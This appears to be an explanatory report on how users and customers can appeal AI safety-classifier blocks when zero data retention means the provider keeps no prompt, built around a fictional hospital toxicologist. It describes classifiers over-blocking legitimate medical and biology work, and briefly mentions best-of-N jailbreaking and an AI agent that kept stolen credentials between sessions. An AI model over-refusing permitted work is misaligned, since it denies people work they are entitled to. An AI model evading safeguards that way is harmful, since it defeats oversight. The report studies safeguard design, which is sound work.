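# Appealing AI safety blocks when the provider cannot read the prompt

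## AI safety blocks and promises not to read prompts

A safety block is an automated decision to refuse, stop or downgrade a request to an AI model because the request appears to break a safety rule. Providers, the companies that run the most capable models, use these blocks mainly against people who want help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both do this.

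The blocks also stop people with ordinary reasons for asking. Someone who is blocked occasionally can usually rephrase the request. Repeated blocks that put a whole organisation's access at risk do more harm, and they are hard to dispute when the provider has promised not to keep the text that triggered them.

### Refusals, blocks and fallbacks

Sometimes the model itself replies that it will not help. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, such a refusal arrives as standard text, like any other reply. The user can then explain the purpose and ask again in the same conversation, losing little more than one turn.

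A classifier block comes from a safety classifier, a separate automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls under a restricted category. It can stop a request that the main model would have answered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company built one for Fable 5, a highly capable model released in June 2026. Staff wrote rules to separate restricted from permitted content, developed training data from those rules, and trained a smaller AI system on the data.

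Explaining a request after a block does not help much. After a classifier refusal, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, or to clear the conversation, because continuing unchanged brings more refusals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that content the user never typed can trigger a block, because the checks on Fable 5 cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as the latest message. In a hospital, the trigger could be an attached patient chart.

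The user gets no answer, and the customer may still pay for the question. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for a biology refusal even when the model has produced nothing. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards, and that it measures few false positives (blocks on harmless requests) in this category. It concedes that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger these refusals. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs a further automated check, then releases or withholds it. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

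A fallback is milder than a refusal because the provider sends the blocked request to a less capable model. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5, for example, go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's own apps notify the user of the switch and keep the conversation on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Customers whose own software sends requests through the API (application programming interface) get no fallback unless they set one up.

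A fallback model gives a weaker answer, and users can't allow for that unless they know about the switch. When Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic silently downgraded some requests about frontier AI development. Researchers objected, and within days the company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back from then on. Users can miss even a recorded switch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. A doctor who reads answers inside hospital software would have similar trouble noticing a switch if the hospital's developers chose not to display the model's name.

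### Why the classifiers catch legitimate work

Some blocks on legitimate prompts are errors, and others are deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it released a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests and allowed everyday health questions and more clinical work. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Anthropic also keeps what it calls a safety margin, which means the classifier deliberately blocks some content that is very likely benign. A block that a user reports as a mistake may therefore be intentional.

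Better tuning will not remove the problem, because the wording of a request often does not show whether it is dangerous. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether an answer does harm depends on who is asking and why, and the classifier has neither piece of information. Such cases are common in medicine. Anthropic mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

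The ambiguity also helps people who want to conceal their purpose. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a case from May 2026 in which a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. Such research can lead to vaccines, but it can also create more dangerous versions of a virus. Anthropic said that the scientists behind the requests it blocked had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. It banned the accounts, although it remained unsure what the scientists intended.

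Providers have begun to relax safety blocks for vetted institutions. OpenAI runs a special access programme for the life sciences and admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

### From a block to an account action

An account action is a warning, suspension or ban that applies to an account, usually after several flags. It affects much more than a single block does, because it can stop work unrelated to the flagged requests.

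OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk, under checks it introduced with GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic likewise bases its warnings to API customers on running thresholds across the whole account, so flags from one department count against every other.

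OpenAI's customers can limit the effect of a block by attaching a scrambled identifier for the individual user to each request, which lets OpenAI cut off one person instead of the entire organisation. In its guidance on cybersecurity requests, OpenAI warns that without such identifiers it may temporarily revoke access for everyone. However, OpenAI says in its documentation on the GPT-5 checks that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a person blocked by mistake has no obvious way to regain access under the same one.

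In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, the operator of a study platform reports that Microsoft's cloud service cut off all of the platform's access to OpenAI's models. The operator suspected that the cause was explicit medical terms in study material uploaded by medical students, and had expected the service to reject only that request. An attempt to open a support ticket led back to the forum. This is the operator's account alone, and the cause is a guess.

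Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. The total includes bans for all reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so it is unclear how many began with a safety classifier.

### Why providers promise not to read prompts

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports on talks with more than a hundred customers, many of them under strict rules about who may see confidential material. Lawyers owe their clients secrecy, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies handle reports of side effects that name patients or could identify them. These customers accepted that a person should review flags from an automated monitor, but they wanted that person to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared for the work. They also objected that if they let another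 company store their data, they would have to tell their own customers and amend their contracts.

Protecting trade secrets is another reason for these promises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists confidential business plans and proprietary research alongside financial records and health data. Stored text can also end up in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked the court to make the company keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI told customers that the demand did not apply to API traffic under its zero data retention terms.

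### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI adds that its personnel cannot review customer content. Anthropic's *API and data retention* specifies that the company stores nothing "at rest" after the API returns its response. By default, however, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days.

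Zero data retention (ZDR) does not switch off the safety classifiers. The provider's computers must hold the request while the model works on it, and the classifier runs on the full text during that time. After sending the response, the provider has no copy of the request that a human could use to check the classifier's decision to block it.

The promise also applies only to customers the provider approves, and it doesn't cover features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files and batch jobs. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models unless it agrees otherwise or the customer joins a scheme that keeps the data in the customer's own storage.

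Several things can survive even where ZDR applies:

- Metadata and account records. OpenAI's exclusion covers customer content. The company still holds account details, usage statistics and billing information.
- Safety signals, meaning the limited output of automated monitoring without the text behind it. OpenAI describes a signal that consists of a category and a severity. Anthropic keeps its classifier results under ZDR so that it can enforce its usage policy.
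- Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these for manual review under every privacy arrangement, because the law obliges it to report apparent abuse material.
- Flagged text, at some providers. Anthropic reserves the right to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, and to keep whatever the law requires.

An appeal depends most on whether the provider used its right to keep the flagged prompt, because a reviewer might then be able to read it. If the provider kept only a category and a severity, the reviewer knows that the system classed the prompt as dangerous biology, for example, but not what it said.

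Hospitals in the United States can instead use Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. It allows storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs rather than requiring immediate deletion. Anthropic recommends it to organisations that handle patient data and says they do not need zero data retention (ZDR) as well. A hospital that chooses ZDR exposes less patient data but has less evidence if something goes wrong.

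### An invented example: the hospital toxicologist

The following case is fictional, and so are the hospital and the provider in it.

A toxicologist is treating a patient who has swallowed several medicines at once. Her hospital runs an assistant on a provider's AI model under a ZDR contract. She pastes in the list of drugs and asks which of them are lethal in combination, at what doses, and how quickly. A safety classifier blocks the request under a biology category. She rewords it and is blocked again, so she telephones a poisons centre, a delay that could harm the patient. Over the next two weeks, she and two colleagues meet the same block while treating other patients. The provider then warns the hospital about repeated high-risk biology requests, and more flags could lead it to cut off access for every ward.

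A dispute like this one has four parties. The toxicologist is the end user, who typed the request. She knows why she asked, but she has no contract with the provider. The hospital is the customer. It signed the contract, received the warning, and answers for what its staff do with the model. The provider runs the model and the classifier, and in this example it has kept only the time of each request, the account, the category and a severity level. The outside reviewer, perhaps an arbitrator, an auditor or a judge, is independent of the other three and has to decide whether the block was right. The text at issue is largely about the patient, who is not a party to the dispute.

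The hospital believes that the provider has made a mistake. It could prove this by handing over the requests, but that would disclose the records it chose ZDR to protect. OpenAI asks real customers who report repeated blocks on harmless work to send the time, the request ID and a brief, redacted description of the task, and to leave out proprietary data and other sensitive information. But the customer has an interest in the outcome, and someone hiding a weapons project could write an equally reassuring description. The hospital still needs a way to show that the block was wrong to someone who cannot see the request.

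## What it takes to contest a decision

The hospital can complain to the provider, and its doctors can reword their questions, but researchers who study automated decisions would say that neither is enough to contest the block. They look for contestability, which *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge an algorithm's decision.

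### What contestability means

Lyons and colleagues studied 65 responses to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on AI ethics. The companies, universities and community groups that responded disagreed about whether contestability matters for its own sake or only because it serves fairness and accountability. Most pictured something like an ordinary appeal, in which a person learns of a decision, receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new decision.

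In *The Right to Contest AI*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, alongside audits and other system-wide regulation. They model it on due process, the procedural protection that American law gives people against the state. Private companies already run similar procedures, such as those for disputing credit-card charges. Kaminski and Urban compare such schemes by how much the law fixes in advance and whether it gives people substantive rights or only a procedure. An AI provider that answered every appeal promptly but had no settled definition of a wrong block would offer only a procedure.

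*Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Marco Almada, another legal scholar, as saying that a contestable system must, at a minimum, let users and third parties "effectively seek human intervention". He also wants the people a system will affect to help design it, so that fewer of them need to appeal later.

In *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020), Sarra argues that the right to contest a decision under EU data protection law is more than a right to human intervention or a right to object to the outcome in general terms. Alfrink and colleagues' definition in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) likewise requires a "procedural relationship" between the people a system judges and the people who control it.

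On this view, a safety block is contestable if the person or organisation it affects can dispute the reasons for it with someone who can examine those reasons and change the decision.

### What falls short of a challenge

Rewording a blocked prompt is closer to what computer scientists call recourse, getting a different decision by changing the input. Lyons and colleagues point out that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the original decision was correct. Anthropic's advice to rephrase or remove the turn that caused a refusal works the same way. The toxicologist might get her answer, but the earlier flags would still count against the hospital.

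Explanation is only part of a challenge, though people often mistake it for the whole. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) distinguishes explainability, which helps people understand a system, from contestability, which lets them challenge its decisions. Lyons and colleagues warn that a company could word its explanations so that fewer people contest its decisions.

An explanation may also leave out the justification, which matters most to someone who disagrees. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. Henin and Le Métayer, who also write on contestable systems, make the same distinction. For example, a provider could explain why it blocked a question about treating an overdose by saying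 that the classifier's score passed the threshold for dangerous biology. To justify the block, the provider would have to say why its rules cover such questions.

Transparency usually concerns the system as a whole. Readers can learn from Anthropic's public account of its biology safeguards which fields they restrict, but not whether the classifier judged a particular request correctly.

Feedback buttons are an even weaker way to contest a block. Anthropic invites users to share feedback so that it can improve its safeguards, and these reports may well help later users. But a provider can collect feedback without answering it, and the block and any flag on the account remain in place.

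Human oversight may not give people a way to appeal. The people who oversee an automated system work for the organisation that runs it, and a person affected by a decision may have no way to reach them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a paper on European law, warns that oversight may fail to protect people unless someone keeps checking that it works, and that it could leave them worse off.

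### The parts of a challenge

A challenge that could change the outcome has six parts:

- Notice. The affected party has to know that the provider blocked or downgraded a request, and how to dispute it. *Challenging the Machine*, which deals with government AI in the United States, cites a constitutional rule that notice must be understandable. The rule binds the state and not AI companies, but users of private services have the same practical need. In a survey of 519 social media users by the researcher Sarah Myers West, 245 chose not to appeal against moderation decisions. Some did not know how to, and others expected no reply.
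- Reasons. Fischman-Afori, in *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, asks online platforms to give reasons that people can understand, and to let them reply with relevant information. "Policy violation" gives the hospital nothing to reply to.
- Access to evidence. The reviewer needs to see what the classifier judged and the rule it was meant to follow. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds material about the model or the wider system where the decision depends on it.
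- A reviewer able to disagree. According to AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the things to examine include a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. In the hospital's case, competence would mean knowing enough toxicology to tell a question about treating a poisoning from a question about causing one.
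- Power to reverse. Many of the Australian responses asked for a remedy such as a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the effects. An answer to the toxicologist's question two weeks later would be useless to her patient. The hospital needs the provider to remove the flags.
- A time limit. Abiri wants short, published deadlines, and does not want a provider's silence to count as a rejection. OpenAI usually allows seven days of continued high-risk requests before it ends an organisation's access, so a review that took a month would come too late.

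Almada suggests that a trusted third party's algorithm could review a decision automatically, without the provider having to open up its own system. Lyons and colleagues expect that people would criticise such a review for the same reasons as the original decision. But it would ease one practical problem, because human reviewers may not keep up with a system that makes a very large number of decisions.

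### Three kinds of complaint

Even with all six parts in place, the hospital would still have to say what was wrong with the block. It could make three complaints, each requiring different evidence.

A user could appeal on the grounds that the classifier misread the facts. For example, it may have mistaken a list of drugs that a patient had already swallowed for a list that someone planned to give. A reviewer has to read the request to judge this, and may need to know something about who sent it.

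A user could appeal on the grounds that the classifier misapplied the rule. Suppose the provider's rules restrict the design of poisons but allow questions about treating poisoning. Blocking a treatment question would then break those rules, even if the classifier had correctly identified what the user was asking. To judge the appeal, the reviewer needs both the request and the exact text of the rule.

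The hospital could instead argue that the classifier classified the request correctly and followed the rule, but that the rule is too broad and blocks work it should allow. A reviewer can consider this argument without reading the toxicologist's prompt. A general description of the work would help, as would figures on how often the rule blocks it. But the reviewer would need authority to change the rule, which is more than the authority to lift one block.

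Disputes that look like errors in applying a rule are often disputes about the rule itself. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work for Reddit, audited more than 193,000 moderation decisions that an AI model had made on Reddit content. Reddit enforced none of the decisions. The researchers gave a second AI model the content, the written rules and the proposed decision, and required it to cite a rule before judging whether the rules supported that decision.

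In one sample, the moderation model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditing model found no support in the rules for the moderation model's decision in 19.4 per cent of these cases. In the other 80.6 per cent, the decision was defensible because either the rules allowed both outcomes or the moderators had relied on unwritten context. When the researchers supplied more detailed versions of the rules for the same 37,286 decisions, the share of ambiguous cases fell by 10.8 percentage points.

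These proportions may not apply to safety blocks, which concern different material, and an AI model did the judging. Still, a provider that counts every disputed block as either "correct" or "an error" is probably missing many cases in which its rules support both answers. O'Herlihy and Català also needed access to the content to separate the moderation model's mistakes from cases where the rules were ambiguous.

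Winning an individual appeal may leave a bad rule in force. Lyons and colleagues describe robodebt, an automated system that Australia used to match welfare payments against tax returns and send people notices of supposed debts. A tribunal overturned some of the debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Many of the people affected had never contested their notices.

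### Testing the complaints on Fable 5

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because it judged that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give real help to someone developing a weapon. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

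Anthropic sorts biology content into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use (it could serve good or bad ends), very likely benign, and clearly benign. The classifier is meant to block harmful and dual-use content, and its safety margin also blocks some of the very likely benign content. At launch that margin was extremely wide.

If a user asked Fable 5 to interpret an ordinary blood test in July 2026 and the question went to the weaker Opus 5 instead, a complaint that the classifier had misread the facts or misapplied the rule would fail. The classifier correctly identified the question as biology, and the rule covered almost all biology.

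The user could fairly say that the rule was too broad, and Anthropic had already conceded much of this. It expected the rule to catch many harmless requests and accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An appeal reviewer with no power over the rule would have had to uphold the fallback.

A user can truthfully argue that a request was harmless and still lose the appeal. The rule is meant to prevent harm, but it applies to any request within a restricted area, and Anthropic drew that area to include requests it believed were very likely benign. To win under the existing rule, the user has to show that the request fell outside the area.

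An appeal depends on whether the provider meant to block the kind of request that was blocked. Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" makes this easy to miss. The company says that false positives will remain, and describes them as very low-risk requests inside the safety margin that still trigger the classifier. It could therefore agree that a block was a false positive and still uphold it.

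The reviewer also needs a rule stated independently of what the classifier did. If the safety margin includes everything the classifier blocks, no block can be a mistake. Anthropic has written rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, and a reviewer could compare a request with those.

For the revised classifier of August 2026, staff consulted experts inside and outside the company, then rewrote the constitution to include detailed exemptions for benign uses. The 85 per cent fall in biology fallbacks means that about 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks would remain if the requests were the same.

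That is a large improvement, and it suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks involved requests Anthropic was willing to allow once it could separate them from the rest. But the figure counts fallbacks whether or not they were mistakes, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones affect harmless requests. The improvement came from rewriting the rule and retraining the classifier. A July user who had appealed because the rule was too broad would have been right, but would have got relief only when the rule changed for everyone.

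Because the revised constitution contains detailed exemptions, users can now argue that a request fits one of them. The toxicologist's question would have been a hard case if she had put it to Fable 5, because it involves both clinical work and toxicology, and the revised classifier allows more clinical work but still blocks toxicology. A reviewer would need the wording of both the exemption and her prompt to settle it, since the category label "biology" would not be enough.

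### The argument that privacy defeats appeal

Zero data retention appears to make that kind of review impossible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A real review needs the evidence behind the decision.
2. The evidence behind a safety block is the prompt.
3. The provider cannot see the prompt after it has processed the request.
4. So no real review of the block is possible.

The case for the first premise is strong. Lyons and colleagues ask what a human reviewer of an algorithm's decision would examine, and find most of the answers unclear. The reviewer might test how the algorithm works, or might make a fresh decision with an independent system. They treat only the input data as plainly open to checking. In a dispute over a safety block, the input is the prompt, which the reviewer doesn't have under zero data retention (ZDR). The reviewer would also need the prompt to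 make a fresh decision.

Abiri goes further and says that reviewers must have "non-derogable access to the record", meaning access that nobody can waive or restrict. He fears appeals that are only for show, and his example is Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. He writes that the board has made Meta more transparent, but that its reliance on the company can limit its independence, its access to data and its influence on what happens afterwards.

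A review without the prompt could easily become an empty formality. The reviewer would have only a category, a severity and the hospital's own account, so the decision would depend on whether they trusted the classifier or the hospital rather than on any finding about the request itself.

But Abiri's demand does not fit confidential customers well. He is concerned with systems that exercise power over the public, and the secrecy he criticises mostly protects the company. Under ZDR, secrecy protects the customer who is appealing. If nobody could waive the reviewer's access, a hospital would have to give up its patient's privacy to defend its account. Knowledge is also less one-sided than usual. Many of the Australian responses complained that decision-makers hold information that the people they judge cannot get. In the hospital's dispute, the provider knows the rule and the classifier, but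 only the hospital knows what its doctor asked.

The second premise is most convincing for complaints that the facts were misread or a rule was misapplied, because both depend on what the request said. It does not hold for complaints that a rule is too broad, because a reviewer can consider those using general descriptions and figures. An organisation facing suspension will usually need to make one of the first two complaints, since it wants particular flags removed from its record.

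The third premise rests on the provider's promise that it cannot read users' prompts, so its staff have nothing to review when a user appeals, even if they are willing to reconsider the block.

Each premise is open to an objection. The objection to the first is that a reviewer without the evidence can still decide by presumption, ruling against whichever side should have supplied it. The objection to the second is that a cryptographic record made at the time of the block might establish something about the prompt without revealing it. The objection to the third is that the promise binds only the provider, so a customer who has kept the prompt could show it to a reviewer.

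## Who holds the prompt after a block

After a block, the customer and any cloud company between it and the provider may each hold a copy of the prompt. In some newer arrangements, the provider's automated systems can reread stored text that its staff cannot open. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their terms in the second half of 2026, mainly so they could monitor many requests together.

### Ordinary zero data retention

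Under ordinary ZDR, which Anthropic now calls Legacy ZDR, the classifier checks each request once, before the provider discards it. OpenAI says its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. If the toxicologist rewords her question, the classifier evaluates the new version without the old one, unless the hospital's software resends the earlier turns.

The provider's staff see at most a safety signal. The customer learns of the block when a request fails or a warning arrives, and its evidence for an appeal is whatever its own software recorded. A hospital can still log its doctors' prompts under ZDR, but if it keeps no logs, perhaps to protect its patients, its only evidence will be the toxicologist's memory and the patient's notes.

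Some of the evidence can survive by accident if a customer uses a feature that legacy ZDR does not cover. The Claude Console, the website where developers try out prompts, is not covered, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to reject such features. Files sent through Anthropic's file-storage feature remain until the customer deletes them or they expire. If the hospital's software uploaded a patient's chart that way, Anthropic would still have the chart after the block but not the question about it.

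Anthropic may also have kept a flagged session, so the hospital should ask about that before arguing over missing evidence.

### Why providers want to look across many requests

A system that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over hundreds of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. It says that espionage and data extortion campaigns also show up only when Anthropic's classifiers can compare many requests.

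Stolen login details are another reason, because unusual traffic on an otherwise respectable account may be the main sign of theft. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

OpenAI makes a similar argument. It is concerned about people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It is also concerned about AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

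Monitoring for patterns across several weeks and accounts makes an appeal harder to answer. A customer accused of sending one dangerous request can show the reviewer that request. But if the provider suspects a pattern, one harmless prompt proves very little, and the reviewer needs the whole sequence.

Reviewers can also use the sequence to clear people. Repeated, slightly reworded questions about lethal doses look a lot like best-of-N jailbreaking until a reviewer learns that three doctors sent them while treating poisoned patients. OpenAI says that broader context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse.

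### Anthropic's 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Covered Models, its term for models whose capabilities it considers a substantial step up in risk. The first were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions of both models in August and the 5.2 versions in November, according to its *Covered Models*.

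The rule mattered only to organisations that had been using Claude without retention, because Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans. An organisation gets an error if it sends a request to Fable 5 without the required retention settings. Anthropic lets a ZDR customer turn on retention for a single workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR everywhere else. A hospital could therefore use the strongest model for research and an older one for patients.

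When a customer uses Anthropic directly, Anthropic stores the prompts and answers, and its automated systems analyse them together. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled route, for example after the automated systems flag something. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot suppress or change the entries. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs.

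Flags go to Anthropic, and the customer may learn of them only through a refusal or a warning. Still, Anthropic is better able to review an appeal here than under ordinary ZDR, because it holds the text and has people who are allowed to read it. Its published policy does not commit them to reading the text when a customer appeals. The policy lists flagged content as an example of when they may read it, but does not specify whether every classifier block counts as a flag.

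In the hospital's case, the warning arrives two weeks after the first block, about 16 days before Anthropic would normally delete the first request. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, but it deletes unflagged sessions on schedule. After a month, the surviving record might contain the questions that looked dangerous and none of the routine clinical work from other sessions. A customer who needs that context should ask Anthropic early on to preserve it, or save its own copy.

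Anthropic reports that customers generally understood the security value of data retention, but that those in regulated industries found it difficult to accept because they had to notify their own clients and meet internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR permits storage that has a legal basis, but a firm's contracts or professional rules can still prohibit it.

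### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, the customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has moved there.

Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. EFS would not satisfy a hospital that wants no machine to re-examine its patients' details.

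Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot review the conversations. When the monitoring finds something, it produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its own storage or through the API. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. To find out what happened, the team has to look up the conversations in the customer's records.

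The customer now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic says human reviewers add value by "clearing false positives", and a hospital pharmacist would probably do this better than a reviewer at an AI company. But a pharmacist who decides a flag was wrong cannot retrain the classifier. Anthropic says EFS doesn't change how the model behaves, so the toxicologist would presumably keep running into the same block.

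One mistaken block might also never produce a Safety Case, because EFS looks for patterns, whereas a real-time classifier stops individual requests. The stored conversation would be more useful to the hospital than the alert, provided its staff can open it in readable form. Stripe, a payments company that worked with Anthropic on the design, expects to keep "conversation logs" in its own Amazon account and to control who reviews them.

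Two organisations that use EFS may have set it up differently, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic refers in its documentation to customers with "Anthropic Human Review off". This suggests that a customer could keep its own logs and still let Anthropic's approved reviewers look at flagged text. A hospital that expects to dispute blocks might prefer this arrangement, if its confidentiality duties allow it.

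Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. Under EFS, Anthropic's batch processing service does not accept new jobs, and its hosted AI agents do not run.

It is also unclear whether the two-year exception applies to EFS. Anthropic says that it may retain flagged sessions "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place", and it describes EFS as a form of ZDR. That seems to conflict with the assurance that it keeps no copy. A customer should get the answer in its contract, because the answer determines whether Anthropic will have any text to consult in a dispute.

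EFS had reached public beta by late November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google. Anthropic had promised but not yet delivered support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June retention policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

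In the meantime, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention (ZDR) for their internal business applications, though it can withdraw this arrangement. As with ordinary ZDR, Anthropic does not retain the prompt, so a hospital using this arrangement has nothing to show a reviewer after a wrongful block unless it keeps its own logs.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

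OpenAI announced a similar design two weeks before Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. In ZDR deployments, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

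In both versions, automated systems analyze related interactions together and send a signal when they find a risk. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to take enforcement action. Its staff don't receive flagged content, except for the images of suspected child abuse that the company has to keep and report.

OpenAI could therefore suspend a hospital based on a label and a severity level. The hospital can investigate using its own records and may choose to share relevant information with OpenAI, which mentions appeals as a reason for sharing. If the hospital decides it cannot disclose the prompts, OpenAI's staff have no more evidence than they had when they suspended it.

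In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that under this design the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. He contrasted this with Anthropic, which then still wanted enough content to investigate cases itself. Anthropic announced EFS about a week later, which made the contrast much weaker.

Gogia thinks the design is feasible but hard to verify. He also says that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record, and that OpenAI never claimed it was. In his view, ZDR has shifted the work of investigating an incident to the customer rather than eliminating it. A large bank already has a team for this work, but a small clinic might get the same alert and have nobody able to investigate it.

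Few details are known about how the system works. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September 2026. It does not appear to have published the paper or announced a wider release by early December, although it may have briefed customers privately. The last confirmed stage is the test with early customers.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges for systems of this kind, along with incidents and software updates. The talk also covers confidential computing, which uses special hardware to limit who can see data during processing.

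### When a cloud company runs the model

Many organisations use Claude through a cloud company, often one that already stores their other data, rather than buying it directly from Anthropic. Who holds the prompt depends on which product they use, and the product names are easy to confuse.

Anthropic handles the retained data on Claude Platform on AWS, which customers reach through Amazon Web Services. Anthropic says Amazon is the data processor on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from various developers, meaning that Amazon handles the data on the customer's behalf. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google.

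The 30-day rule applies on all these platforms. A Bedrock customer has to turn on retention to use Fable 5. Anthropic says the retained text stays in Amazon's environment, and it refers customers to Amazon's documentation for details. Anthropic's rules about approved reviewers and access logs may not apply at Amazon, so a hospital on Bedrock needs to ask Amazon what its automated systems read, who on its staff can open the text, and where alerts go.

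The answers are clearer for customers who add EFS. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and on Google's version, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Its staff can't review the conversations, and the alert goes to the customer.

An appeal through a cloud company may involve two businesses, each with part of what a reviewer needs. For example, Amazon might hold the disputed prompt while Anthropic wrote the rule, so Amazon probably can't help with a complaint that the rule is too broad. The operator of the study platform that lost its access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud could not find the right place to complain. A customer should ask before signing which company will hear an appeal and whether that company can reverse the decision.

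### How retention can help a blocked user

If the classifier wrongly blocks someone, the stored prompt may be their best evidence. Customers, however, mostly discuss the risks of storing prompts. A stored prompt can leak, a court can demand it, and a reviewer may find something in it that the customer never meant to reveal.

A competent reviewer who could read the toxicologist's request would probably see within minutes that she was treating a poisoning. Under ZDR, the provider deletes the text that would explain the flags but may keep the flags.

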